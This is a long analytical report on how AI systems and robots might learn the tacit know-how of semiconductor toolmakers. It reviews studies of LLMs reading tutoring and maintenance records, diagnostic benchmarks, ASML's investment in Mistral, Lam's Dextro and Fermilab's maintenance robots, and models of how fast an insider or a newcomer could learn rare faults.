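|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the conversations | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps from the conversations | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

Novices given the eight steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts than those given the experts' own account (p < 0.01). The experts' account helped no more than the steps GPT-4o wrote from its general training alone.

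In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself and scored 0.25 points higher with the eight steps than with the experts' account. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave similar results, but the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did no better with the steps it had extracted than with no guidance. Steps based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, while adding more conversations eventually stopped helping.

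### How much of the gain was tone

Roughly four-fifths of the eight steps' advantage over the experts' account came from the scores for caring. The two groups of novices did not differ significantly in their scores for usefulness. Around 60% of the replies from novices with the eight steps began with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of the replies from novices whose steps GPT-4o had written without the conversations.

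The experts' account was also poorly designed for training novices. It lists about ten options under each of its last two steps, and encouraging the pupil is only one of them. When Cho and colleagues limited GPT-4o to three steps, its advantage disappeared. The experts evidently knew that pupils need encouragement and said so, but in a format that made the advice easy to miss. So the result is weaker evidence than it seems that experts know things they cannot put into words.

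GPT-4o's scoring was least reliable for usefulness, which is more relevant to repairs than caring is. Eight experienced tutors checked 40 replies, and their rankings correlated well with GPT-4o's on caring (0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

The exclusions may also have made guidance look better than it was. The attention check asked people which steps they had not been shown, so it could hardly apply to the group that saw no steps. That group lost one member, while the others lost between six and 15. This matters less when comparing the eight steps with the experts' account, because both groups received guidance.

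### Maths mistakes and machine faults

Diagnosing a fault resembles tutoring in that a wrong answer, like an alarm, can have several causes, and an expert chooses a next step that will help to tell them apart. Toolmakers may also have records much like Wang's pairs of replies. When an ASML engineer in a fab passes a fault to second-line support, the file could contain both the engineer's first approach and the specialist's, and a model could compare thousands of such files.

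However, a tutor's entire reply is in the text, whereas a service engineer's notes are often incomplete. GPT-4o also mainly improved the novices' tone, which wouldn't help an engineer choose the right repair. Diagnosis would be the better test in one respect, because a toolmaker could check afterwards whether the machine met its specification instead of asking another model for a score.

### Reading maintenance orders

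Most factories keep written records of repairs, but few of these records are as clear as a tutor's reply. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes records from a rice-processing plant, where "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" means that a bearing on the dryer elevator was changed. Other remarks mix English and Hindi, and the field for the cause is usually empty.

Raj wrote a program that uses hand-written rules to extract the component, failure type and other details from such records. Because the plant's real records could not be published, Raj tested the program on 400 artificial records with known answers, and compared it with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download.

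| Detail to extract | Correct with rules | Correct with the language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 96.2% | 87.2% |
| Type of failure | 88.9% | 55.4% |
| Root cause | 62.3% | 46.9% |
| Action taken | 93.0% | 92.5% |

One recurring error was that the model took labels literally. Staff often mark a repair as "preventive" even though the part has already failed, and the model treated these repairs as planned work. When Raj let the model override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the results. A technician at the plant could have explained the labelling problem in a sentence, so this is another case of relational knowledge.

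The model was more useful as a second reader that could fill gaps and flag disagreements but not overrule the rules. It filled in eight missing actions and five missing symptoms correctly, and two of each incorrectly. The combined program identified the most common cause of a recurring failure in 23 of 28 cases, but so did the rules alone, so the language model did not improve this result. Counting the causes that staff had typed in identified it in 15 cases.

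Raj acknowledges that the test favours the rules, because the same person wrote both the rules and the program that generated the records. Real records would contain abbreviations that the rules don't cover, and a language model might handle those better. Raj also tested only one model, on a low reasoning setting.

Another part of the program, which writes questions about repeated failures, could be more useful to a toolmaker. It writes a question when the same machine has failed in the same way at least twice and fewer than half of those failures have a well-supported cause. It also suggests whom to ask, usually the technician who has worked on the failure most often. The answers could fill gaps in the records, but nobody has yet tested whether technicians would answer the questions.

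### Choosing what to check

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested language models on deciding what to check after an alarm for 16 types of equipment, mostly the air handlers, chillers and boilers that heat and cool buildings. They turned 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a machine and the readings that triggered an alarm, and the model must choose which action fits or which does not.

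Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 29 models, scored 73.6% on average across the types of equipment. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample of the questions. This comparison does not show that the model would beat a specialist, because De Silva and colleagues say the questions need specialist knowledge beyond operating experience. The correct answers were the actions listed in the rules, and nobody checked them by repairing a machine.

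The model did much worse when De Silva and colleagues altered the questions. With ten answer choices instead of four, its score fell to 59.8%. When they reworded and reordered those questions, it answered both versions correctly only 48% of the time. They also reversed the comparisons in the alarm, for instance from above a limit to below it, and added "None of the above" as an option. The original action no longer followed from the readings, but Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. The equivalent mistake in a fab would be to recommend the same repair whether a chamber's pressure was too high or too low.

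Some of the models may have picked answers because their wording resembled the question's. A simple program that chose the answer most similar to the question beat 14 of the 29 models when there were ten answers to choose from. Similar wording explains less of the best models' performance. The top four lost only about two percentage points when De Silva and colleagues replaced words that gave away an answer by also appearing in the question.

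Removing the short description of the equipment also lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 10.2% in the three models that De Silva and colleagues tested. Even two chambers of the same design can behave differently, so an assistant in a fab would probably need a more detailed description. Newer language models may already do better on the altered questions, but a toolmaker would be wise to include some in its own tests.

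### Infineon's failure reports

In *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025) used real records from the chip industry. They built an assistant for engineers at the German chipmaker Infineon who work out why chips have failed. The assistant could search past cases and the company's internal wiki, and run a separate program that looks for air pockets in a chip's packaging.

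On 15 typical questions, the best version averaged 3.6 out of 5. Mixtral 8x7B, an early Mistral model, both wrote that version's answers and graded them against reference answers. Infineon's engineers would be better graders. Dobrovsky and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the instructions could make answers worse, because the models copied irrelevant details from the examples, such as job numbers.

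The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably score higher. But in the early experiments, the clarity of the question and whether the assistant could find the relevant information affected the scores more than the assistant's design did.

### Finding the person who knows

If the answer is not in the records, a colleague may still know it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built to find such people. It questions a junior employee first, identifies what is still missing and follows suggestions about whom to ask next.

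The agent was tested in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees, with a language model playing every employee. The agent had to describe a data table, but knowledge of the table's columns was scattered among the employees. In 94.9% of the simulations, its final description mentioned every column. It usually managed this without speaking to the one employee who had known everything from the start. In the largest companies, it needed about 36 conversations on average.

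However, mentioning a column is easier than describing it correctly. The simulated employees were also unusually easy to question, because each had a written list of what they knew. Real engineers may be busy, remember a detail wrongly or keep it to themselves, as some of Collins's laser builders did. The study therefore tests how well an agent can find relational knowledge when people are willing to share it. An agent investigating an EUV fault would also have to question engineers at Zeiss and Trumpf, who may not be allowed to answer.

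Zuin and colleagues work for Kunumi, a company that has begun trying the agent with real employees. They say that early results suggest better documentation, but they give no figures.

### ASML's stake in Mistral

ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models, in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. It invested another 400 million euros in September 2026 to keep its stake at about 11%, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). IO+'s *Macron tours ASML as Europe chases chip sovereignty* (2026) says the first investment was meant to bring Mistral's models into ASML's engineering design, and so improve the productivity of ASML's machines and the quality of its software. Vels reports a broader aim of building systems that interpret ASML's data in real time and continually adjust thousands of machine settings.

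Some work is apparently under way, as Mistral says it supports more than 125 large customers on critical AI projects and names ASML as one of them (*Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein*, finanzen.at, 2026). Other parts are still plans. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML among five organisations that have bought several years of computing capacity in data centres that do not yet exist.

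None of these accounts gives a measured result, such as time saved per repair or fewer faults passed to second-line support. They also don't say whether Mistral's models are learning from ASML's service records, which may be the best written source of its engineers' judgement. We can infer little about either question from the size of the investment, because ASML had other reasons to invest. finanzen.at reports that Mistral's valuation rose to more than 21 billion euros in September, which would make an 11% stake worth about 2.3 billion. The French and Dutch governments also want a stronger European AI industry.

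Measured results from other toolmakers are hard to find too. Lam has published a detailed account of its process game, but the algorithms in it were not language models.

### Can advice teach hand skills?

The tests above all ended with a written answer or a choice from a list. A repair also requires a person or robot that can do the physical work.

A novice replacing the warped cooling hose that Brienna Hall found could learn from a language model which line to drain, whose permission to get and how tight to make the fittings. The novice could also learn from it to feel along the hose for a change in shape, but would still have to learn by touch how much a normal hose gives.

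One of the few large trials of AI help with practical work, published in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices in a biology laboratory to work with or without mid-2025 language models. Those with the models did not do significantly better on the trial's main measure.

This is some evidence against the idea that good advice quickly makes a novice competent at the bench. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate benefit, and the models tested are now well over a year old. The main result also doesn't explain why the help made so little difference. The novices may have lacked hand skills, asked the wrong questions or failed to notice bad advice. The result might not apply to a toolmaker's trainees, who would have a tested procedure to follow and often some technical training.

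There seems to be no comparable public trial of a language model guiding repairs on chipmaking tools, with or without a headset. A headset with a camera could help with mistakes a novice doesn't know she is making, such as fitting a part the wrong way round. It would give the model much less information about how hard she was pressing, though a torque wrench or force sensor connected to the model could supply some.

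A toolmaker could run a trial on the practice modules in its training centres. All the trainees would replace the same part using the written procedure, and half would also have help from a model. Instructors who did not know which trainees had used the model would then inspect the work. If half of the unaided trainees succeeded, a trial with 153 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if about 72% of the aided trainees succeeded. A smaller benefit could still be valuable, but detecting it would take more people.

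The toolmaker should also repeat the test a month later, with nobody using the model. If the trainees who had used the model still do better, they learned something from its advice; if not, they were probably only following instructions.

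## What robots can and cannot yet do in assembling, aligning and servicing tools

A technician can use a language model to find out which bolt to loosen, but a person or a robot still has to loosen it. Lam Research launched Dextro, a robot arm that maintains its process tools, in December 2024. Oitzman (2024) reported in *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* that several advanced fabs were already using it. At Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, a different robot arm lines up vacuum parts in a cleanroom and pushes them together, but staff still fit the bolts by hand (Parise, Aiazzi and Narug, 2026, *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab*).

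### The manual work, one operation at a time

Toolmakers publish few tolerances for manual work, so the table combines the available figures with general engineering practice.

| Operation | Accuracy needed | What a person relies on | Automation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching into a crowded chamber | Often a few millimetres of clearance | Touch, when an arm blocks the view | Dextro does set tasks on some Lam tools |
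| Connecting cables and hoses | Typically a fraction of a millimetre at the connector | Sight, and the feel of a connector clicking into place | Apparently none on chip tools |
| Tightening a seal evenly | A set torque for each bolt | A torque wrench, and the feel of a crossed thread | Dextro secures parts; powered screwdrivers control torque |
| Swapping a collector mirror | Not published | Sight, guides and a feel for resistance | Technicians follow a written procedure |
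| Aligning optics | Under a micrometre in Zeiss's EUV optics | Measuring instruments | Motors, and sometimes robots |
| Cleaning without shedding particles | A limit on the particle count | Sight and a particle counter | Dextro cleans parts; Fermilab has a prototype |

Cables and hoses are hard for robots to handle because they bend. A robot can calculate where the far end of a rigid part is from where it grips the part, but the grip position isn't enough to locate the free end of a hose. A person watches the free end and adjusts without much thought.

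Sealing a vacuum chamber takes more care than strength. The lid closes on a rubber ring. If a technician fully tightens one bolt first, the lid tilts and squeezes the ring unevenly, so technicians go back and forth across the lid, tightening each bolt a little at a time. ASML requires its associate engineers in Tainan to record torques and dimensions, and to check for leaks after a job. Atlas Copco, which sells torque-controlled screwdrivers to the chip industry, describes servicing etchers as extremely critical because every chamber must be perfectly sealed. Its screwdrivers can control how tight a bolt is, but someone still has to start the bolt straight.

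Once all the parts entering a cleanroom are clean, the operator is the main source of contamination, according to Parise and colleagues. A robot can therefore be worth using for cleaning even if it is slower and clumsier than a technician.

### Why nanometre machines do not need nanometre hands

A lithography machine positions wafers to within a few nanometres, but nobody installs its parts that accurately. Its designers plan for each part to be placed roughly and then aligned in stages. Each stage only has to bring the part close enough for the next one to correct the remaining error.

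Suppose a robot has to replace a small mirror module. The figures here are invented but realistic. The arm can return to a position to within 0.05 millimetres, and its camera locates the machine to within 0.2. In the worst case the errors add up:

0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 millimetres

Tapered guide pins can capture a module that is up to 2 millimetres out of place, which leaves the robot plenty of margin for error. The pins guide the module onto a kinematic mount, where three balls under the module rest in three V-shaped grooves. Each ball touches both sides of its groove, making six points of contact. A rigid object can move in six ways (along three directions and around three axes), so six contacts are just enough to fix the module's position without straining it. If the robot lifts the module out and puts it back, the module returns to within about a micrometre of its original position.

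The new module differs slightly from the old one, so its mirror may still be 80 micrometres from the right position. A sensor measures the error, and a motorised actuator with a range of 100 micrometres in each direction and a step of 10 nanometres corrects it:

80 micrometres ÷ 10 nanometres = 8,000 steps

The actuator can stop within half a step, or 5 nanometres, of the target, plus any error from the sensor. So the robot's initial placement could be 50,000 times less accurate than the actuator's final step.

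Dirt is a bigger threat to alignment than an unsteady hand. If a 10-micrometre speck lifts one side of a 300-millimetre-wide mount, the mirror tilts by about 33 millionths of a radian. Reflection doubles the angle, so the light lands about 67 micrometres off target a metre away. The actuators might correct this, but the mirror could move again if the speck later crumbled. A robot therefore has to keep the grooves clean and detect when the module hasn't seated properly.

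The final alignment often needs no sense of touch at all. Machines that join optical fibres, for instance, move one fibre while they measure how much light gets through. For two identical fibres that are out of line by a distance d, the share is roughly:

share of light = e^(−d²/w²)

Here w is the radius of the light beam in the fibre, about 5.2 micrometres in a common type. An error of 1 micrometre still lets 96% of the light through, and an error of 5 micrometres 40%. At 20 micrometres, less than a millionth gets through, so the machine has to search in a spiral until it finds light, then move in whichever direction makes it brighter. An EUV machine's optics are harder to align because several mirrors can cause similar errors, but Zeiss's staff also rely on instruments rather than on what they can see or feel.

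### A vacuum part in a Fermilab cleanroom

Fermilab has used this staged approach on real hardware. The laboratory is building superconducting cavities, which are hollow metal chambers that accelerate particles. A little dust can spoil them. The robot's main job is to attach a coupler, the part that feeds radio power into a cavity. Its arm can lift 16 kilograms but is limited to 40% of full speed in an ISO class 5 cleanroom, which is less clean than the most advanced fabs.

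The team first used the arm on a cavity within four months of unpacking it. In the autumn of 2025, it helped to assemble a string of five cavities in about four weeks, fitting three couplers and nine bellows (flexible metal tubes). But a person had to guide the alignment by eye while standing close to the open cavity. After about three years of development in all, the team had a version that aligns a coupler without help:

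1. A camera on the arm's wrist photographs the cavity's flange, the flat ring to which the coupler attaches. Two AI vision models locate 15 or 16 of its 16 bolt holes in every picture.
2. The camera looks at the flange from several angles, and the software combines up to five estimates of its position. It stops if they point to a systematic error.
3. The arm moves in a straight line from 200 millimetres away to 100, then to the flange, with a check before each move.
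4. The arm pushes the coupler forward half a millimetre at a time until the force reaches a set value between 20 and 100 newtons. If it gets 10 millimetres past the expected position without meeting enough resistance, it stops and gives a warning.

This takes about a minute, plus five minutes beforehand to measure how the arm is holding the coupler. People then insert the bolts. The method also worked on another type of cavity, where the gap between bolts and holes is only about 0.4 millimetres. If that is the difference in diameter between bolt and hole, the coupler can be no more than 0.2 millimetres off centre.

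The arm measures force to within 5.5 newtons. That is accurate enough to tell whether a metal part has touched a flange, but probably not to detect the slight warping that Brienna Hall felt in a cooling hose. A more sensitive fingertip sensor might do better.

Parise and colleagues do not give a success rate for the automatic version or compare it with a skilled operator. They report that the earlier installations on single cavities caused no detectable harm. Cavities that had been free of field emission, an electrical fault that dust can cause, stayed free of it.

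They have also tested a second arm that blows parts clean until a particle counter shows they are clean enough. So far it has only worked in a test set-up, but a measurement replaces a person's judgement about when to stop.

### Dextro in customers' fabs

Maintenance by robots is still new. *Maintenance automation*, a paper on machine tools published in 2025 from a manuscript dated January 2022, stated that no practical solution was known. Lam launched Dextro less than three years after the manuscript's date.

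Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* describes Dextro's work as repetitive tasks such as installing, securing and cleaning parts that wear out.

Lam has steadily expanded what its Dextro robot can do. In July 2025 its chief executive, Tim Archer, said Lam had adapted Dextro to three more types of tool in the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat (2025). By April 2026 it covered eight types, up from six a quarter earlier, and the first unit for a deposition tool was due to ship within months, according to AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the following quarter's call, Archer said the number of maintenance tasks that could be automated had doubled since the start of the year, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

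He didn't give the number, and going from five tasks to ten would be much less impressive than going from 50 to 100. He also said that with Dextro, tools were available for more of the time and more of them worked properly after the first attempt at maintenance, but he gave no figures for either. These are a seller's claims to investors. Archer said the rollout of Dextro and Lam's related software was in its "very early stages", in an installed base of more than 100,000 chambers.

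Some evidence from outside Lam supports the plausible claim that robots work more consistently than people. In *Robotic chip-scale nanofabrication for superior consistency* (2025), researchers used a robot arm for some of the steps in making small chips with superconducting junctions. For junctions 350 nanometres wide, the average electrical resistance varied by 2.1% between the robot's chips and by 7.2% between chips that people had made. However, the second figure pools several people's work, and the researchers concede that one expert might be very consistent too. The robot also could not detect when it had misplaced a chip, a mistake most people would see at once.

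### Robots that inspect, carry and might one day repair

Other robots in fabs mostly inspect equipment or carry wafers. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to inspect the areas below its cleanrooms. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two of them in Singapore have walked nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections since April, completing 99% of their missions. That is a good result for inspection, where a robot can repeat a failed mission, but a failed repair may leave the chamber open or damaged.

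GlobalFoundries will also test Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, from early 2027, but the two companies have not yet decided which tasks it will try. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to use more than 100 humanoids in its older fabs. In a video, the first of these robots loads a wafer carrier into a machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. Specialised equipment already does that job in modern fabs.

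Samsung and Tokyo Electron are aiming more directly at maintenance. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots in September 2026, and maintenance is likely to be its first target, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the team is still planning the robots' routes and collecting data. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) notes that coverage of Samsung's plan omits how long each task takes and how often a person has to step in. Tokyo Electron is working with the chip designer Nvidia on robots for maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Herald Business' *Tokyo Electron teams up with Nvidia to accelerate agentic AI, robotics solutions*, which gives no results.

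In the summer of 2025, the trade association SEMI and two Korean industry bodies surveyed 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, respondents expected automated preventive maintenance in 8.23 years, or late 2033, and about half expected it to take ten years, according to 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*. They know the equipment well, but they may not have foreseen how quickly AI would improve in the year after the survey.

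### Learned movements and long jobs

Fermilab's robot uses AI models to find the bolt holes, but engineers programmed its movements. Programmed movements work for a rigid part that always goes in the same way. A hose hangs differently each time, so it may be easier to let the robot learn how to handle it. Research robots have used recordings of a person steering the arm, and their own practice, to learn to plug in connectors and route cables on laboratory benches.

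No one seems to have published success rates for robots that use learned movements to service chip tools. Results from a laboratory bench can mislead, because the robot may have practised on the same connector in the same place, with good lighting and a person to reset the bench after each failure. A service robot has to work around neighbouring pipes, keep particles out of the chamber and leave the machine safe if something goes wrong.

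Long jobs are also much harder than short ones. If a repair has 50 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 60% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A robot would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps to complete 90% of jobs. Alternatively, if it detected and corrected nine out of ten of its failures, it would fail at only 0.1% of steps and complete 95% of jobs. Fermilab's robot can detect some failures, such as a coupler that meets no resistance, but it then stops and waits for a person. This is sensible in a cleanroom, but someone has to be available.

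Unattended service would require much more. The robot, or another machine, would have to lock off the power, fetch the right part, fit it, check for leaks and confirm that the tool worked. It would also have to recognise damage that its instructions didn't cover. Dextro and Fermilab's arm each do a few of these things, so a robot that a technician supervises is likely to be useful long before one that works alone.

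### Force and touch data

Companies have plenty of text and video for training AI systems, but much less data on force and touch. Public robot datasets consist mostly of video and arm positions. Some include force or touch readings, but usually from handling household objects or simple parts. Readings from one kind of fingertip sensor can also be hard to use with another.

Toolmakers have some records of their own, such as the torques that ASML's associates write down and that powered screwdrivers can store automatically. But a bolt can reach the right final torque and still be badly fitted. Suppose a bolt should turn 12 times before it reaches 8 newton-metres. If its thread is crossed, it might reach that torque after three turns, and the record would show nothing wrong. A system would need both torque and angle recorded throughout the turning to learn the difference that a technician feels.

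Dextro could supply data like this each time it works on a tool, though Lam hasn't said whether it keeps or trains on the data. Toolmakers could also fit sensors to the wrenches and practice modules in their training centres. Trainees would make many of the mistakes that a robot has to learn to recognise but that experienced technicians rarely make.

Simulation might fill some of the gaps. Fermilab has reproduced its whole process in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and Parise and colleagues suggest using the simulation to train AI models. Tokyo Electron expects Nvidia's software to speed up its robot training. Simulators are good for checking whether an arm will hit something, but less reliable for friction, rubber seals and cables, where touch matters most.

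### Redesigning the tools for robots

Toolmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by redesigning the machine so that connectors align themselves, bolts stay attached to the part, and everything that wears out can be reached from one side. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) takes this approach for computers in space, where no technician can visit. It proposes putting the parts that need replacing most often into cartridges, which a simple dedicated mechanism would exchange. Such a mechanism moves in fewer ways than a general-purpose arm, so it is more repeatable and easier to test. More flexible arms would handle the less common jobs.

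A chip tool designed like this would take less skill to work on, for a person as well as a robot. ASML's separate door for the collector, for example, helps human technicians. After a good redesign, a new recruit may be able to do the job well enough that a robot adds little.

Frequent design changes are a strong argument against specialised equipment. Fermilab chose a programmable arm partly because its custom steel and aluminium tooling was expensive and became obsolete whenever a component changed. Differences between machines cause a similar problem. 아시아경제 reports that the industry has no common standards for how much a service robot must carry, how much room it has or how it reaches the parts. Samsung will have to standardise its maintenance procedures before it can use robots.

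Low volumes matter too, though perhaps less for cost than one might expect. Suppose an hour of lost production on an EUV machine costs $120,000, and a redesign saves four hours a year on each of 50 machines:

50 × 4 × $120,000 = $24 million a year

That could pay for a lot of engineering, at least if the fab would have used the extra hours and the toolmaker could charge for them.

Proving that the robot is reliable is harder. If it completes 300 jobs without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. If 50 EUV machines each need a job once a quarter, completing 300 jobs would take a year and a half, and ASML might change the design before the test was over. With 4,000 identical etch chambers that each need a job once a month, it would take a little over two days, provided every chamber had a robot available. Lam has more than 40,000 chambers of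 one broad type of etcher in the field, though not all are the same model, so it can learn from repetition much faster than ASML can.

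## How fast AI could learn the know-how, inside a toolmaker and outside

A toolmaker can use its installed machines to prove that a robot is reliable, and an AI system could also learn from the machines' faults, measurements and repairs. An established toolmaker has hundreds or thousands of machines in use, while a newcomer may have a single prototype. For some kinds of know-how, this difference probably matters more than how clever the AI is.

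### Inside ASML and outside it

An AI system inside ASML could read decades of service logs and question the engineers who wrote them. It could ask Zeiss for a measurement, or try an idea on an installed machine if the customer agreed. A system working for a newcomer would have patents, papers, and perhaps some second-hand parts and a few former ASML employees to question. It would also start with some answers that Cymer's engineers had to find themselves, such as hitting each tin droplet twice.

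Many companies fall between insider and outsider. A chipmaker has the machines and their logs but not the design drawings. AMEC is an insider in etch but would be an outsider in lithography.

### A simple model of learning time

If engineers learn by trial and error, the time they need is roughly:

learning time = number of trials × (time to run + time to measure + time to decide) ÷ number of tools

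AI can shorten the time to decide and may reduce the number of trials. It can't do much about the rest unless somebody also changes the equipment.

The mirrors that Penkov and colleagues made give a rough idea of how long a trial takes compared with measuring its result. The exposures for each mirror took about an hour and a half. The X-ray measurement took place outside the laboratory, and at least one result was not due until the next day. For illustration, the table assumes two hours to run a trial, 24 to measure the result and, for an engineer, ten to decide what to try next. It also assumes that work continues day and night for 100 trials, about the number that Kanarik and colleagues give for developing an etch process. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

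| Change | Hours per trial | Trials | Tools | Days to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer decides | 36 | 100 | 1 | 150 |
| AI decides ten times as fast | 27 | 100 | 1 | 113 |
| AI also needs half as many trials | 27 | 50 | 1 | 56 |
| An instrument on site measures in two hours | 5 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Four tools run trials side by side | 5 | 50 | 4 | 2.6 |

Faster decisions help surprisingly little. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows what happens when only one part of a job speeds up:

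speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is this part's share of the total time, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Deciding takes ten of the 36 hours, so p is about 0.28. If AI decides ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.33 times as fast. Even instant decisions would raise that only to 1.38.

Halving the number of trials helps more, and Lam's combination of expert and algorithm roughly halved the cost of finding a recipe. But the biggest gain in the table comes from the new measuring instrument, which need not involve AI. Decisions may also already cost less than trials. The model fees for all the agent's sessions in the mirror study came to about $42, far less than one etch trial costs at Lam.

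The last row also assumes that the trials don't depend on one another. In the mirror study, the agent based its first correction on two finished mirrors and its second on the mirror that followed, so extra machines could not have combined the two corrections into one. When each trial depends on the last, learning takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round. If each improvement to an EUV collector needs a 23-day test, five successive improvements would take nearly four months, even for an AI system that decided instantly and had 300 machines.

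### Faults that occur once in ten machine-years

Sometimes nobody can choose when to run the trial, because the engineers have to wait for a fault. The expected number of cases is:

cases = fault rate × number of machines × years

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in ten machine-years. ASML has a little over 300 EUV machines in use, so it would see about 30 cases a year, while a newcomer with one prototype would see one every ten years on average. If such faults occur at random, the newcomer would have a 37% chance of seeing none in its first ten years.

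Suppose an AI system needs 20 cases to learn to distinguish this fault from similar ones. The table shows how long it would wait for them, with one assumption changed at a time. The middle column uses 20 machines, the number of immersion scanners Aishengna plans to make in 2027.

| Assumption | 300 machines | 20 machines | One prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, one per ten machine-years | 8 months | 10 years | 200 years |
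| The AI needs only two cases | 3.5 weeks | 1 year | 20 years |
| A third of the records give the right cause | 2 years | 30 years | 600 years |
| The fault occurs once in 100 machine-years | 6.7 years | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| The fault occurs monthly on each machine | 2 days | 1 month | 20 months |

Learning from fewer cases shortens every wait by the same factor, so the newcomer still waits 300 times as long as ASML. The newcomer does best with common faults. If its AI needed only two cases of a fault that occurs monthly on each machine, one prototype would supply them in two months.

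Faults that each stop a machine only once a decade on average can still cause a newcomer frequent breakdowns, because a complex machine can have many of them. If there were 200 such faults, a single machine would break down about 20 times a year, and in its first year nearly every breakdown would be new to the newcomer's engineers. An AI system with records from 300 machines would see 95% of the faults within about five weeks, while one with records from a single machine would need 30 years.

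These figures probably exaggerate ASML's advantage. Its machines include several models, and little may be learned about one model from a case on another. A newcomer's engineers can also cause faults deliberately, for instance by blocking a cooling line, but only faults that somebody has thought of.

### Why learning might be fast

An AI system has to learn something only once. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that a company could copy whole teams of AI workers, as well as its best individual ones, with "all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". ASML might need around five years to double its service workforce by training people, whereas copying an AI system would take only as long as finding computers to run it. Copying a team might also preserve some of its collective knowledge, which a company usually loses when it hires people one at a time.

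The best reply is that copying an AI system only duplicates what it has already learned. Copying would therefore help ASML far more than a newcomer, at least until somebody stole the system. A trained AI system is a set of files, so a toolmaker that trained one on its know-how could make that know-how easier to steal.

An AI system could also learn from pooled records. A human engineer may see a rare fault once in a career, but an AI system could read the records of every case in every fab. However, customers keep their recipes secret, and technicians often don't record how they found the cause. Poor records can triple the wait, as the table shows, but a wait of two years would still be short compared with a career, so ASML wouldn't need perfect records to benefit.

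AI might also learn more than people do from each trial. In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, an online essay on how AI could speed up physical production, a co-author guessed that a superintelligent AI would learn perhaps ten times as much from each experiment and each unit produced, but only as a one-off gain. A reader thought the AI might keep learning at a faster rate, and compared it to modern engineers, who can build a rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders without physics or precise measurements might have needed a thousand failures. The co-author conceded that a steeper learning curve was plausible.

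This disagreement matters more for a newcomer than for ASML. On the aircraft learning curve, each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, so a one-off tenfold increase in experience would cut it by 52%. If AI made the curve steeper, so that each doubling cut labour by 36%, the savings would overtake that one-off gain only after cumulative output had risen tenfold. For ASML, that means building 3,400 EUV machines in total, which would take about 36 more years at the 85 or so a year it plans for 2027. A newcomer that had built one machine would reach that point with its tenth.

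The bridge example also has a limit. Engineers can calculate the load on a rope because they know which forces matter, but no one can calculate the effect of a contaminant without knowing it is in the chamber.

### AI that directs workers and builds factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) present the most ambitious version of the fast case in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought. They expect growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally much smaller machines replace the robots. In the first stage, workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. The AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

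Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough factors: two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office staff who switch to manual work. Only the first seems likely to apply in full to ASML. The factor for better-run firms comes from the gap between average firms and the best, and ASML already leads its field. The factor for extra workers is also doubtful in the short term, because an ASML recruit trains for close to a year before working alone. That leaves about a twofold gain from bringing average workers closer to the best, similar to the difference between Lam's junior and senior engineers. A newcomer with an inexperienced organisation might gain more.

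Several readers questioned the first stage. One argued that nobody can micromanage a person into being good at a physical task, because muscle memory takes practice. The objection is fair for jobs that depend on touch, but much of a service engineer's work is following steps in the right order and knowing what to check. AI could help with those parts without the engineer having to learn a new manual skill.

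The second stage could help a newcomer more because it would give the AI more machines to learn from. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories could double the number of robots in about a year. If a newcomer could also double its lithography machines every year, starting with one, it would accumulate 200 machine-years, and with them the 20 cases of the rare fault, in about seven years instead of 200.

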